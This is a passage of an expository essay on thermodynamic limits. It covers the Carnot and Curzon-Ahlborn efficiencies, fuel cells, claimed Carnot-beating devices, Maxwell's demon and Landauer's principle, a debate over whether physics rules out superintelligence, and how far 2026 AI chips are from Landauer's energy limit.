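The left side is the engine's power. As η approaches ηC, the last factor shrinks to zero, and so does the greatest possible power. If the Carnot limit is 50% and Θ stays the same, the inequality allows the most power at an efficiency of 25%. At 45% efficiency it allows 36% of that maximum, at 49% about 8%, and at 49.9% less than 1%.

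Saito, Giuliano Benenti and Giulio Casati had earlier suggested that a magnetic field might let an engine deliver power at the full Carnot efficiency. The 2016 proof rules this out for any engine that obeys classical mechanics and exchanges heat with surroundings whose effect on the engine depends only on the engine's present state. Shiraishi and colleagues note that the proof covers practically every realistic engine except truly quantum ones.

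Later work has tested both of those conditions. *Hierarchy of entropy production and thermodynamic trade-off relations in non-Markovian systems* (2026) derives the same kind of trade-off for surroundings that have a memory. *Superconducting-like heat current* (2020) finds that quantum coherence, in which a system is in several states at once, can effectively cancel the trade-off between heat flow and wasted energy. A quantum engine might therefore come close to Carnot's limit while still producing useful power, but it would not exceed the limit.

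### A benchmark that power stations exceed

Some reports of broken limits refer to a lower figure than Carnot's. The Curzon-Ahlborn formula,

1 − √(Tc/Th),

estimates an engine's efficiency when it runs at maximum power. The simplest way to derive it is to imagine an ideal engine whose working fluid, at temperature x, receives heat at a rate proportional to Th − x. If x is close to Th, the efficiency is high but hardly any heat flows. If x is close to Tc, a lot of heat flows but almost none of it becomes work. The power is proportional to

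(Th − x)(1 − Tc/x),

which is greatest when x is √(Th × Tc). For a source at 1,200 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the best fluid temperature is 600 kelvin, and the efficiency is 50% instead of Carnot's 75%.

Curzon and Ahlborn compared the formula with real power stations and concluded that it was "an accurate guide to the best performance of real heat engines" (quoted in *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics*, 2014). The formula is often a good estimate, but it isn't a limit. *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (Esposito, Kawai and colleagues, 2010) lists temperatures and efficiencies for 13 power stations, six of which are more efficient than the formula predicts. Sizewell B, a British nuclear station working between 581 and 288 kelvin, has an observed efficiency of 36%, compared with about 30% from the formula and a Carnot limit of 50%. Keadby's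 64.18% is also higher than the 60% that the formula gives for gas at 1,870 kelvin.

The Curzon-Ahlborn formula can fail in two ways. First, it assumes that the hot and cold parts of the cycle are equally wasteful. Esposito and colleagues showed that, depending on how the waste is divided, engines that waste little energy when run slowly can have an efficiency at maximum power anywhere between ηC/2 and ηC/(2 − ηC). But Sizewell B exceeds even the top of that range, about 34%.

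The more important reason is that a power station doesn't have to run at maximum power. *Efficiency at and near Maximum Power of Low-Dissipation Heat Engines* (2015) points out that real plants should run slightly below maximum power to gain considerably higher efficiency. If an engine with a Carnot limit of 50% followed the curve from the 2016 proof exactly, raising its efficiency from 25% to 30% would reduce its power by only 4%, a loss that an operator who pays for fuel would usually accept.

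### Fuel cells

A hydrogen fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to make water and sends electrons from the reaction through a wire as an electric current. Many fuel cells run at around 80 °C. A heat engine working between 80 °C and a room at 25 °C could be at most 16% efficient, but hydrogen fuel-cell power plants can turn up to 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity. People often cite fuel cells as machines that beat the Carnot limit for this reason.

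Fuel cells don't fit the proof's first assumption, because their energy arrives in a chemical and doesn't have to be turned into heat first. The second law still limits them, but in a different way. Making a mole of liquid water (18 grams) from hydrogen and oxygen at 25 °C releases 285.8 kilojoules. At most 237.2 kilojoules of this can become electrical work, according to DoITPoMS's *Efficiency and reaction conditions*, a University of Cambridge teaching page. That makes the efficiency limit 83%.

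The cell has to give the missing 48.6 kilojoules to the room as heat. The water has less entropy than the gases that form it, by about 163 joules per kelvin per mole, and the heat makes up for that drop by raising the room's entropy. At 298 kelvin (25 °C), this takes 163 × 298 joules, or 48.6 kilojoules.

Sources often give a higher limit. The heater manufacturer MHI, for example, gives about 94% because it assumes that the water leaves as vapour. The maximum work is then 228.6 kilojoules, and the fuel's energy counts as 241.8. NPTEL's *Module 9*, a set of course notes on energy storage, explains that this fuel energy is 44 kilojoules lower because it leaves out the heat that the vapour would release if it condensed. Makers of gas power stations usually leave this heat out too. If they included it, Keadby's 64.18% would be about 58%. A fair comparison between a fuel cell and a power station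 has to treat the water the same way for both.

The limit also depends on how the cell runs. *Maximum conversion efficiency of hydrogen fuel cells* (2018) calculates a maximum efficiency of 75.7% for hydrogen and air in the least favourable case. This maximum rises towards 100% as the cell receives more air, up to about seven times what the reaction needs.

Fuel cells don't always have the higher limit. The work available from the reaction falls as the cell gets hotter, to 177.4 kilojoules at 1,000 °C, whereas a heat engine's limit rises with the temperature of its source. For a source that stays at 1,870 kelvin, the Carnot limit is 84%, slightly higher than the fuel cell's 83%. A fuel cell's practical advantage is that it can work well without any part having to withstand such heat.

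### Electrons that never settle to one temperature

A stronger challenge came in 2025, when Institute of Science Tokyo and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT announced a device that turns waste heat into electricity. The university's press release, *Breaking barriers in energy-harvesting using quantum physics*, describes the device as surpassing "traditional thermodynamic limits such as Carnot efficiency".

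Yamazaki, Uemura and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Efficient heat-energy conversion from a non-thermal Tomonaga-Luttinger liquid*. A Tomonaga-Luttinger liquid is a line of electrons that interact so strongly that they move collectively. Energy put into most materials soon spreads out until everything has the same temperature, but in this liquid it can stay unevenly distributed. The team made the liquid along the edges of a semiconductor chip, in a 6-tesla magnetic field at about 0.15 kelvin.

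A transistor on the chip produced the waste heat, which travelled along the edge to a harvester 2 micrometres away. The harvester was a quantum dot that lets electrons through only at a chosen energy. When electrons with enough energy cross the dot against an opposing voltage, they deliver electrical work.

The team could put the same heat, roughly 400 femtowatts (4 × 10⁻¹³ watts), into the electrons in two ways. When the transistor let through about 3% of the electrons at a high voltage, a few electrons had a lot of energy and most had little. When it let through about half of them at a lower voltage, the energy was spread almost as it would be at a single temperature.

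| | Electrons that don't settle | Electrons close to one temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from the transistor | 380 femtowatts | 420 femtowatts |
| Highest voltage that still gave power | 130 microvolts | 50 microvolts |
| Idealized efficiency as power falls to zero | 65% | 58% |
| Idealized efficiency at maximum power | 45% | 35% |

Yamazaki and colleagues measured the voltages, but they write that they did not measure efficiency directly. They found the energies and voltages at which the real dot produced power, then calculated how efficient a perfect dot with a single energy level would be under those conditions. For example, if each electron takes 100 units of heat from the source and delivers 65 units of electrical energy, the idealized efficiency is 65%.

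The real output was far smaller. The dot could pass at most about 20 picoamperes, which at 130 microvolts gives about 2.6 femtowatts, so the device turned less than 1% of the transistor's heat into electricity. Toshimasa Fujisawa, who led the research, called the power "still minimal" in JST's *Institute of Science Tokyo and collaborators develop technology for highly efficient thermoelectric* (2025).

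The claim to beat the Carnot limit rests on a model of the electrons. In the model, if all the electrons had settled, the source would be at 0.49 kelvin and the other side of the dot at 0.27 kelvin, which gives a Carnot limit of 45%. The efficiency with unsettled electrons exceeds this limit in the simulation, and so does the experimental estimate of 65%. But the estimate for the comparison state, which is supposed to be nearly thermal, is also above the limit, at 58%, so the method isn't precise enough to show by how much the unsettled electrons exceed it. The team says the 58% is very uncertain because it comes from measurements at small voltages. The difference in voltage, 130 microvolts against about 50, is much better evidence that the unsettled electrons are a better source.

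### Why the second law stands

In the Carnot proof, a source that gives up heat Qh loses entropy Qh/Th. That step requires the source to have a single temperature, which the electrons in the Tokyo experiment don't have.

Suppose one tub holds a kilogram of water at 350 kelvin and another holds a kilogram at 290 kelvin. An ideal engine running between them could produce about 12 kilojoules of work before they reached the same temperature. If somebody mixes the water first, it all ends up at 320 kelvin. The total energy is the same, but mixing has raised the entropy, and an engine can no longer get work from the water without something colder or hotter.

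The electrons in the experiment are like the unmixed tubs. In the team's model, about 12% of them have a temperature of 1.35 kelvin and the rest are at 0.18 kelvin. An engine running between two bodies at those temperatures could be up to 87% efficient, so an efficiency of 65% wouldn't be surprising. The 45% limit applies after the electrons have mixed.

Yamazaki and colleagues also calculated that the entropy stays about the same while the electrons spread out along the edge, and that it is lower than it would be if they settled to one temperature. The harvester can use that difference, just as an engine can use the difference between the tubs. The experiment therefore showed a promising way to keep waste heat useful for longer, and it gives no reason to doubt the second law.

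### Quantum engines that use up a reserve

Another claim from 2025 depends on the engine's starting state. A University of Stuttgart press release, *More efficient than Carnot* (idw, 2025), has the subtitle "Quantum mechanics trumps the second law of thermodynamics". It announces work from *Correlated quantum machines beyond the standard second law* (2024), in which Aguilar and Lutz say their result should not count as a violation of that law.

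The theory concerns very small engines that are correlated with their surroundings, so measuring one would reveal something about the other. The usual proof of the Carnot limit assumes that the engine and its surroundings start out uncorrelated. Using up correlations can supply work, a little like running down a battery. Since correlations are a kind of information, this is related to the puzzle of Maxwell's demon.

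Aguilar and Lutz simulated an engine made of two vibrating parts, each connected to 300 others that acted as a source of heat or cold. For one choice of temperatures, the Carnot limit was 53%. The engine exceeded it at first, but over repeated cycles it created entropy and used up its reserve, and its efficiency settled at about 50%. They suggest refilling the reserve by letting the engine return to balance with its surroundings before restarting it. A full account would have to include any work and entropy from that step.

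*Correlation-boosted quantum engine* (2022) describes an experiment in which an engine built with existing quantum technology exceeded the standard Carnot limit by consuming quantum correlations. It also uses the second law to derive a more general limit that accounts for these correlations.

### A checklist for energy claims

The same questions apply to a device that supposedly beats the Carnot limit and to one that seems to produce energy from nothing.

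1. **Where does the accounting boundary lie?** Researchers once reported an energy efficiency of 288% for a process in which bacteria make hydrogen from organic matter. They had counted the electricity they supplied but not the energy in the organic matter. In the Tokyo experiment, the boundary leaves out the refrigerator that kept the chip near absolute zero. Such refrigerators typically draw several kilowatts, more than 10¹⁵ times the heat that the transistor produced. Leaving it out makes sense if the chip has to be cold anyway, as in many quantum computers, but not if the device is supposed to power a laptop.

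2. **Does the source have a single temperature?** If it doesn't, putting an average temperature into Carnot's formula can give a limit that is too low, as with the electrons. Using the highest temperature can give one that is too high, as with the power station. The reliable method is to calculate how much entropy the source loses as it gives up its energy.

3. **What did it cost to prepare the source?** Hydrogen is an excellent fuel, but somebody has to make it, and splitting water takes at least as much work as an ideal fuel cell gets back. Waste heat is different, because the transistor or factory would have produced it anyway. If a machine needs a specially prepared source, the work of preparing it belongs in the account.

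4. **Does the device run in a full cycle?** Compressed air in a cylinder can push a piston while drawing heat from the room, and in the ideal case it turns all of that heat into work. Carnot's limit for an engine with only the room as a source is zero, so this looks like a spectacular violation. But the air has expanded, and compressing it again at the same temperature takes at least as much work as it delivered. A demonstration should therefore last for many cycles and end with every part as it was at the start.

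5. **Did anybody measure the net output?** An efficiency calculated for an ideal component may be useful to physicists, but it doesn't show that a machine delivers energy. A convincing test measures all the energy that goes in and all the work that comes out, over the same period, and reports the uncertainty. If there is still a surplus that the second law forbids, a second laboratory should run the device with its own meters.

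## Whether knowledge can replace energy: Maxwell's demon

The proof of the Carnot limit treats heat as molecular motion that nobody can follow in detail. A being that could see each molecule and react in time might turn heat into work without the usual waste. This is the oldest argument that intelligence could violate the second law of thermodynamics.

### A being that sorts molecules

James Clerk Maxwell described such a being in a letter in 1867 and later in his book *Theory of Heat*. *Accelerate Science Winter School* (2021) quotes the passage from the book. A vessel of air has the same temperature throughout, but its molecules move at different speeds. A wall with a small hole divides the vessel into A and B. The being opens the hole when a fast molecule approaches from A or a slow one from B, and otherwise keeps it closed. B gets hotter and A gets colder, although the being has done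 no work. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, and the being could start sorting again.

Lord Kelvin later called the being a demon. In 1912 Marian Smoluchowski pointed out that heat would also affect the demon's equipment. Suppose a tiny sprung door replaces the demon and opens only when a molecule hits it from one side. A door light enough for one molecule to push open will also flap at random once it is as warm as the gas, letting molecules back through. Norton (2013), in *All Shook Up*, calls this the most successful answer to the demon. But Smoluchowski left open whether an intelligent being could do better than an automatic door.

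### Szilard's engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a box containing a single molecule, with surroundings at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and checks which half the molecule is in. It then attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition into the empty half. The molecule loses energy each time it hits the partition and regains it as heat from the surroundings. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the molecule can move through the whole box again, and the demon can repeat the cycle.

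The average pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up pressure times change in volume, as the space doubles from half the box to the whole box, gives

W = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so each cycle yields about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. To get this energy, the demon needs one bit of knowledge, which is whether the molecule is on the left or the right. Without that bit, it would attach the weight the wrong way round half the time.

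All of this work comes from surroundings at a single temperature, for which Carnot's limit on efficiency is zero. The surroundings lose k ln 2 of entropy in each cycle, so if the second law holds, something else must gain at least as much.

### The cost of forgetting

Szilard thought that finding out where the molecule was produced the offsetting entropy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, approached the question from computing and in 1961 attributed that entropy to erasing the memory. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 brings that entropy to zero. Since total entropy can't fall on average, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

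Charles Bennett, also at IBM, applied this to the demon in 1982 and defended the argument in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). Looking at the molecule requires no minimum amount of energy, because copying a bit into a blank memory is reversible. Subtracting the original from the copy makes the memory blank again. But after the partition has moved, the demon's memory holds the only record in the box of whether the molecule was on the left or right. The demon has to erase that bit to start the next cycle in the same state as the first. Oliver Penrose independently reached the same conclusion, according to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014).

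In an ideal cycle, the accounts look like this, with entropy in units of k ln 2 and work in units of kT ln 2:

| Step | Entropy of the gas | Entropy of the surroundings | Entropy of the memory | Work gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the molecule | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Let it push the partition | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Erase the memory | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Whole cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A demon with a large blank memory could put off erasing and collect work in the meantime. Blank memory then acts as a kind of fuel, which runs out when the memory is full.

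### What a terabyte is worth

Real measurements contain errors, and real systems are more complicated than a box with one molecule. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, derived a more general bound. For a system with surroundings at a single temperature, the work that a demon can extract is at most

−ΔF + kT I.

Here −ΔF is the drop in the system's free energy, which is the work it could have supplied without a demon. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the demon learns about the system from its reading, in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). In Szilard's engine, a perfect reading gives 0.693 nats, while a sensor that is right 90% of the time gives only about 0.37, so the most work it can yield is about 0.37 kT.

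For an engine between a hot source and cold surroundings, the bound is the Carnot limit plus kTc I, where Tc is the temperature of the surroundings. The 600-kelvin engine in the last section could deliver at most 500 joules per cycle. To get 501 joules, a demon would need 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of information about the molecules, or about 44 million terabytes. Sagawa and Ueda point out that the second law still holds because the demon must also use energy to process its information. Their proof makes restrictive assumptions about how the demon acts on its readings, and *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) extends the result to more general measurement and feedback.

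If every bit in a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) were perfect knowledge about molecules at 300 kelvin, the terabyte would yield 23 nanojoules of work, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about 2 millimetres. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence similarly estimates that improving the efficiency of an everyday engine this way would mean burning "an internet's worth of data each second". He adds that the effect is clearly important in the chemistry of living cells, where the energies involved are also a few kT.

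Knowledge can yield far more energy when it gives access to energy that is already available. A four-digit code contains about 13 bits. That much knowledge about molecules could yield about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, yet the code may unlock a car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery. The energy comes from the battery, so it belongs to the −ΔF part of the bound. A superintelligence could be very good at finding such stores and wasting less of their energy. The kT I limit applies only when knowledge is supposed to replace the battery.

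### Demons in the laboratory

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built the first demon of Szilard's type, described in *Information heat engine* (2010). They fixed a particle made of 287-nanometre plastic beads to a glass surface so that it could rotate in water. Electric fields made turning in one direction like climbing a spiral staircase, where each step up required energy comparable to kT. Collisions with water molecules sometimes knocked the particle up a step, but more often down.

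Every 44 milliseconds, a camera recorded the particle's angle. If the angle was in a chosen range, a computer changed the field 1.1 milliseconds later, so that the particle tended to settle one step higher. Otherwise it did nothing. The particle climbed the stairs, gaining more free energy than the field changes supplied.

The particle was in the chosen range 5.9% of the time, so each measurement provided 0.22 nats of information on average. The gain was 0.062 kT per measurement, 28% of the maximum possible from that information. When the computer waited too long before acting, its information was out of date and the particle went down the stairs instead.

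The team counted the particle's energy but not the energy used by the demon, which consisted of ordinary laboratory equipment. The particle gained energy at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ watts. If the camera and computer together drew 100 watts, they used more than 10²² times as much.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the other half of the argument, the energy needed to erase information, in an experiment first published in 2012. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto give the full account in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). The team stored one bit in the position of a glass bead 2 micrometres wide, held in water by a laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second. The bead stayed near one point or the other, and the team counted left as 0 and right as 1.

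To erase the bit, they weakened the laser, which lowered the energy barrier between the two points from over 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. Then they moved the water cell so that the water's drag pushed the bead to the left, and finally they raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whichever side the bead started on, and repeated it a few hundred times at each setting.

Slower erasure released less heat. Pushing the bead for 10 seconds released about 1.5 kT on average, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at 0.72 kT for very slow erasure, compared with Landauer's limit of 0.693 kT. The results agree well with the limit but are not a precise measurement of it, because each average was uncertain by about 0.15 kT and the analysis counted only runs in which the bead ended on the correct side. The 2014 experiment repeated the test more precisely, using electronic feedback to create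 the two resting places.

Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit using 78% of the energy set by Landauer's limit. Their bit was a tiny vibrating lever, and a controller pulled it to the left or right depending on which side of the midpoint it was on. When the controller switched exactly at the midpoint, slow erasure took the full energy set by the limit. When it waited until the lever was about 0.17 nanometres past the midpoint, each crossing took a little energy out of the lever and cooled it. The average energy needed for erasure then fell to 0.54 kT.

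But to wait, the controller has to store which side the lever came from. Dago and Bellon identify this memory as a hidden demon and write that the Landauer limit "remains a universal constraint". If the delay were long enough, the measured work would fall to zero, but the controller would then hold the whole bit, and erasing it there would take the full kT ln 2 of energy. The energy accounting therefore has to include the controller.

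*Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (Wei, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes another engine, which uses a single calcium ion. Measuring a quantum system can disturb it and give it energy, and this engine uses that energy in place of a hot source. Its efficiency was 59.1%, compared with 50% for a standard design, the Otto cycle, at the same settings. The 50% is a benchmark for that design, not a limit set by the second law.

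The team counted the minimum energy needed to reset the demon's memory, but the apparatus didn't carry out the reset. The demon also didn't act on each reading as it came. Measuring the ion heats it, so the team collected the readings first, then cooled the ion and prepared it again in the state corresponding to each result. The experiment tests the physics of such an engine, but a complete demon would have to measure, act and erase in one device.

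### How far luck can go

In some individual runs, the bead released less heat than Landauer's limit, and in a few it absorbed heat. This doesn't contradict the second law, which concerns averages. Small systems often break the older, stricter form of the law, but only briefly and by small amounts.

A result called the Jarzynski equality shows how small. Suppose a system starts in balance with surroundings at temperature T, and somebody puts it through a fixed cycle of changes. If w is the work gained in one run, then over many runs the average of

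e^(w/kT)

is exactly 1. Every run contributes a positive number to that average. If a gain of W or more happened with a probability greater than e^(−W/kT), those runs alone would push the average above 1. The chance of gaining at least W is therefore at most e^(−W/kT).

This limits the chance to about 37% for a gain of one kT and about 1 in 22,000 for 10 kT. For one nanojoule, the exponent is about −2.4 × 10¹¹, so the chance is at most one in a number with about 105 billion digits. A trillion machines each trying a trillion times a second for the age of the universe would make about 10⁴² attempts, which would shorten that number by only 42 digits.

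Choosing when to act improves the demon's odds, but its information limits how much. Toyabe and colleagues tested a version of the equality for systems with feedback, in which the average can exceed 1 but not the number of outcomes that the measurement can distinguish. With b bits there are at most 2ᵇ outcomes, so the chance of gaining W is at most 2ᵇ × e^(−W/kT). For a gain of one nanojoule, this chance stays negligible until b is close to 3.5 × 10¹¹ bits, or 44 gigabytes, which is the same ratio as 23 nanojoules per terabyte.

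Szilard compared nature to a well-run casino, where a gambler may win occasionally but no system guarantees a profit. Myrvold (2020) quotes the comparison in *Shakin' All Over* to explain why the second law has to be a statement about averages. A cleverer gambler can calculate the odds better, but no game in this casino favours the gambler.

### Objections to Landauer's principle

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether Landauer's principle explains why the demon fails. John Earman and John Norton objected that the principle depends on the second law, so using it to defend that law is circular. Bennett thinks this objection has the most merit. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thinks it still helps to show where the demon has to expend energy.

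Earman and Norton are right that the demon story is not independent evidence for the second law. Myrvold gives a partial answer by deriving both the law and the principle from the statistics of molecules. His proof assumes that the sources of heat start out in thermal equilibrium and that whatever controls the process is included in the system. If a single procedure resets either of two distinguishable states to the same final state, creating entropy δ₁ in one case and δ₂ in the other, then

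e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1.

An engineer can reduce the entropy created by resetting a 0, but only by increasing the entropy created by resetting a 1. If resetting a 0 creates 0.1k of entropy, resetting a 1 must create at least 2.35k. The average of the two cannot be below k ln 2.

Earman and Norton also proposed a way for the demon to avoid erasing anything unknown. It would have two programs, one for "left" and one for "right". The "right" program runs only when the memory holds "right", so it can end by resetting that known value to "left", the starting value. Bennett replies that both programs then continue to the same next instruction, with nothing in the demon recording which one it ran. Merging two paths this way loses one bit, just as erasing does, and requires the same minimum increase in entropy. In *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Bub also argues that destroying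 information requires a minimum increase in entropy but acquiring it does not.

Norton later objected that the standard theory ignores the entropy a process must create to finish despite the random motion of molecules. Norton's *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* argues that random fluctuations stop a perfectly efficient molecular process from ever reaching completion. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025) calculates how much entropy is needed. A process that creates k ln 2 of entropy is only twice as likely to be found finished as back where it started. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20, or about 3k, which is more than four times Landauer's figure. Norton concludes that talk of information has been a distraction.

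Myrvold disagrees, arguing that a process can come as close as one likes to perfect efficiency even when fluctuations are large. The bead experiments don't settle the dispute, because they counted the heat the bead gave to the water but not the energy used by the laser and the motor that moved the cell.

The outcome hardly matters for the demon. Norton still finds a minimum entropy increase of k ln 2 for what he calls strong erasure, in which the same procedure erases either state and leaves no trace of it in the surroundings. If he is also right about fluctuations, erasure creates more entropy than Landauer thought, and the demon is even worse off. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) offers another explanation, that quantum uncertainty prevents the demon from sorting molecules by speed. These writers disagree about why the demon fails, but none expects it to power an engine.

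### Lawrence's comparison with perpetual motion

Lawrence has tried to use the demon to argue against superintelligence. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he imagines the car makers of 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel. The second law explains why they would have failed, and Lawrence looks for a similar law about intelligence. The demon is a reason to think one might exist, because it links decisions to entropy. In a footnote, he limits his argument to a "superintelligence singularity", which usually means runaway self-improvement.

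In his March talk *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, Lawrence (2026) lists four limits that he says claims of superintelligence violate. No system can learn infinitely fast, because each observation carries a limited amount of information. Memory is finite, computing requires energy by Landauer's principle, and no physical process is perfectly efficient.

All four limits rule out a machine with infinite abilities, which a literal singularity would require. They don't rule out an AI system that is far more capable than the best humans but has finite speed, memory and energy use. The human brain is subject to the same limits, so they don't show that human ability is anywhere near the maximum.

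Lawrence's own figures suggest that machines could be far more energy-efficient than the brain. He takes the brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, at the low end of published estimates. If each operation erased one bit at 300 kelvin, the minimum energy under Landauer's limit would be about 100 joules a year. The brain uses about 6 × 10⁸ joules a year, or six million times as much. Lawrence notes that collecting and moving data would add to the minimum, and more operations don't automatically mean more intelligence. Even so, Landauer's limit would not prevent a machine from doing thousands of times as much computing as a brain with the same energy.

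He is also more tentative elsewhere. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, he asks whether an impossibility theorem might follow if the laws, data or computing needed for perfect prediction turned out to be irreducible, and answers "I don't know". Such a theorem would apply to a being that can predict everything, which is much harder than outperforming people. His mathematical work so far concerns an "inaccessible game", a model of a system that no outside observer can get information from. Its rules lead to a relation equivalent to Landauer's principle, but he warns that the work may contain clumsy errors. In October, Lawrence (2026) again put the comparison with perpetual motion as a question in *Information and Intelligence*: "Same fundamental impossibility?"

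On present evidence, the second law of thermodynamics does not rule out superintelligence. A perpetual motion machine would have to lower total entropy every cycle, whereas a superintelligence would only need energy for its computing, as brains and computers already do. But Maxwell's demon does rule out a superintelligence that uses knowledge to get around the second law, because the entropy of its memory would count toward the total.

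## How far computers are from their energy limit

Landauer's limit also restricts how much computing a joule can do. To calculate the resulting ceiling for AI chips, we need to know how many bits a chip must erase in each arithmetic operation. Using a common estimate, the ceiling is about three million times the energy efficiency of the best chips of 2026.

### From bits to operations

At 300 kelvin, erasing one bit releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying and adding short numbers, many of them only 8 bits long. Forethought reasons that such an operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and adds a few more erasures for intermediate results. At ten erasures per operation, a chip could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

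The figure of ten erasures per operation is a rough guess, and people disagree about it by a factor of 100,000. In the comments on *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a forum post, one commenter starts from a PlayStation 5, which draws 200 watts and performs 10¹³ operations a second. At Landauer's limit, 200 watts would be enough for nearly 10²³ erasures a second, or 10¹⁰ per operation. The commenter attributes six of those ten orders of magnitude to the bits that each operation must erase. Someone replied that a million erasures per operation is "a bit excessive".

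If each operation had to use a million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, the ceiling would be only 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, and today's chips would be about 30-fold below it. But a million is closer to what an ordinary circuit uses than to a physical minimum. The PlayStation's figure is for 32-bit numbers, and a conventional 32-bit multiplier contains thousands of transistors, each of which uses many times Landauer's minimum to switch reliably. Even ten times the minimum could be too high, because a program that multiplies large tables of numbers uses each number many times and need not erase it after every step. The ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ therefore rests on an uncertain assumption, and is accurate to perhaps a factor of ten for 8-bit arithmetic that discards its inputs.

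### The best chips of 2026

NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes two power settings for the chip, 2,300 watts for the most speed and 1,800 watts for the most computing per watt. In July, AMD launched a rival, the MI455X, rated at 20.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. AMD's specifications give no power figure, but *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* (Tom's Hardware) cites a projection of around 1,700 watts.

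OpenAI has designed a chip, Jalapeño, for running AI models rather than training them. Its second version performs 13.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second at 700 watts, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). That version was still at the factory in August.

Dividing speed by power gives operations per joule:

| Chip | Power | 8-bit operations per joule | 4-bit operations per joule |
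|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, fastest setting | 2,300 W | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Rubin, efficient setting | 1,800 W | up to 9.7 × 10¹² | up to 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| MI455X | about 1,700 W (projected) | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| Jalapeño, second version | 700 W | no figure | 1.9 × 10¹³ |

These are peak speeds, and real programs run slower because parts of the chip wait for data. A data centre also powers other equipment. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips works out at 7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule.

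The best figure, about 10¹³ operations per joule, is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. Forethought found the same gap in March 2025 because it credited the chips of that time with 10¹³, which was high for 8-bit work. Chu and colleagues put Rubin at about 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of the GB200, NVIDIA's leading chip in early 2025. The GB200 drew 1,200 watts, so it performed about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Chips have roughly doubled in efficiency since then. Using 4-bit numbers doesn't narrow the gap much, because operations on shorter numbers also erase fewer bits, which raises the ceiling.

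### Where the energy goes

The most detailed public account of these losses is *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), by researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. It collects typical figures for the energy use of present chips, nearly all of which are built with CMOS transistor technology. The last column compares each figure with the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

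| Task | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Switch one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 femtojoules | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 femtojoules | 50 million |
| Send one bit across the chip | 600 femtojoules | 200 million |
| Fetch one bit from the main memory | about 5,000 femtojoules | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations on it, so designers try to use each number many times before fetching another. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) likewise describes a chip that keeps a model's data close to the circuits that use it.

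Most of these losses come from charging and discharging wires and transistors. If a wire has capacitance C (the charge it holds per volt), charging it to a voltage V and discharging it wastes CV² of energy. A typical wire between neighbouring transistors is about 240 nanometres long and wastes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 0.7 volts, about 8,000 times Landauer's minimum. Halving the voltage would cut the waste to a quarter.

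Transistors stop working well at low voltages. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, the current changes tenfold for every 60 millivolts. At 36 millivolts, the lowest voltage at which switching is possible even in theory, the "on" and "off" currents would differ only by a factor of four, and a chip would need a lot of extra circuitry to tell them apart. Ho and colleagues think 100 millivolts is the lowest realistic value.

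Leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are switched off, used to look like a serious obstacle. At the 10 nanoamperes per transistor reported for older designs, a chip with 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts when idle. Newer transistors, which wrap the control electrode around a thin fin of silicon, leak so much less that the same calculation gives 0.01 watts.

Cooling and power supply add about a tenth to the electricity that computers use in an efficient data centre, and about half in an average one. Eliminating this overhead would improve energy efficiency less than a year or two of ordinary progress in chips does.

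### What present technology has left

Ho and colleagues then asked how far CMOS could go if engineers pushed it as far as they could. Their formula for the energy of one operation has a term for transistors and a term for wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

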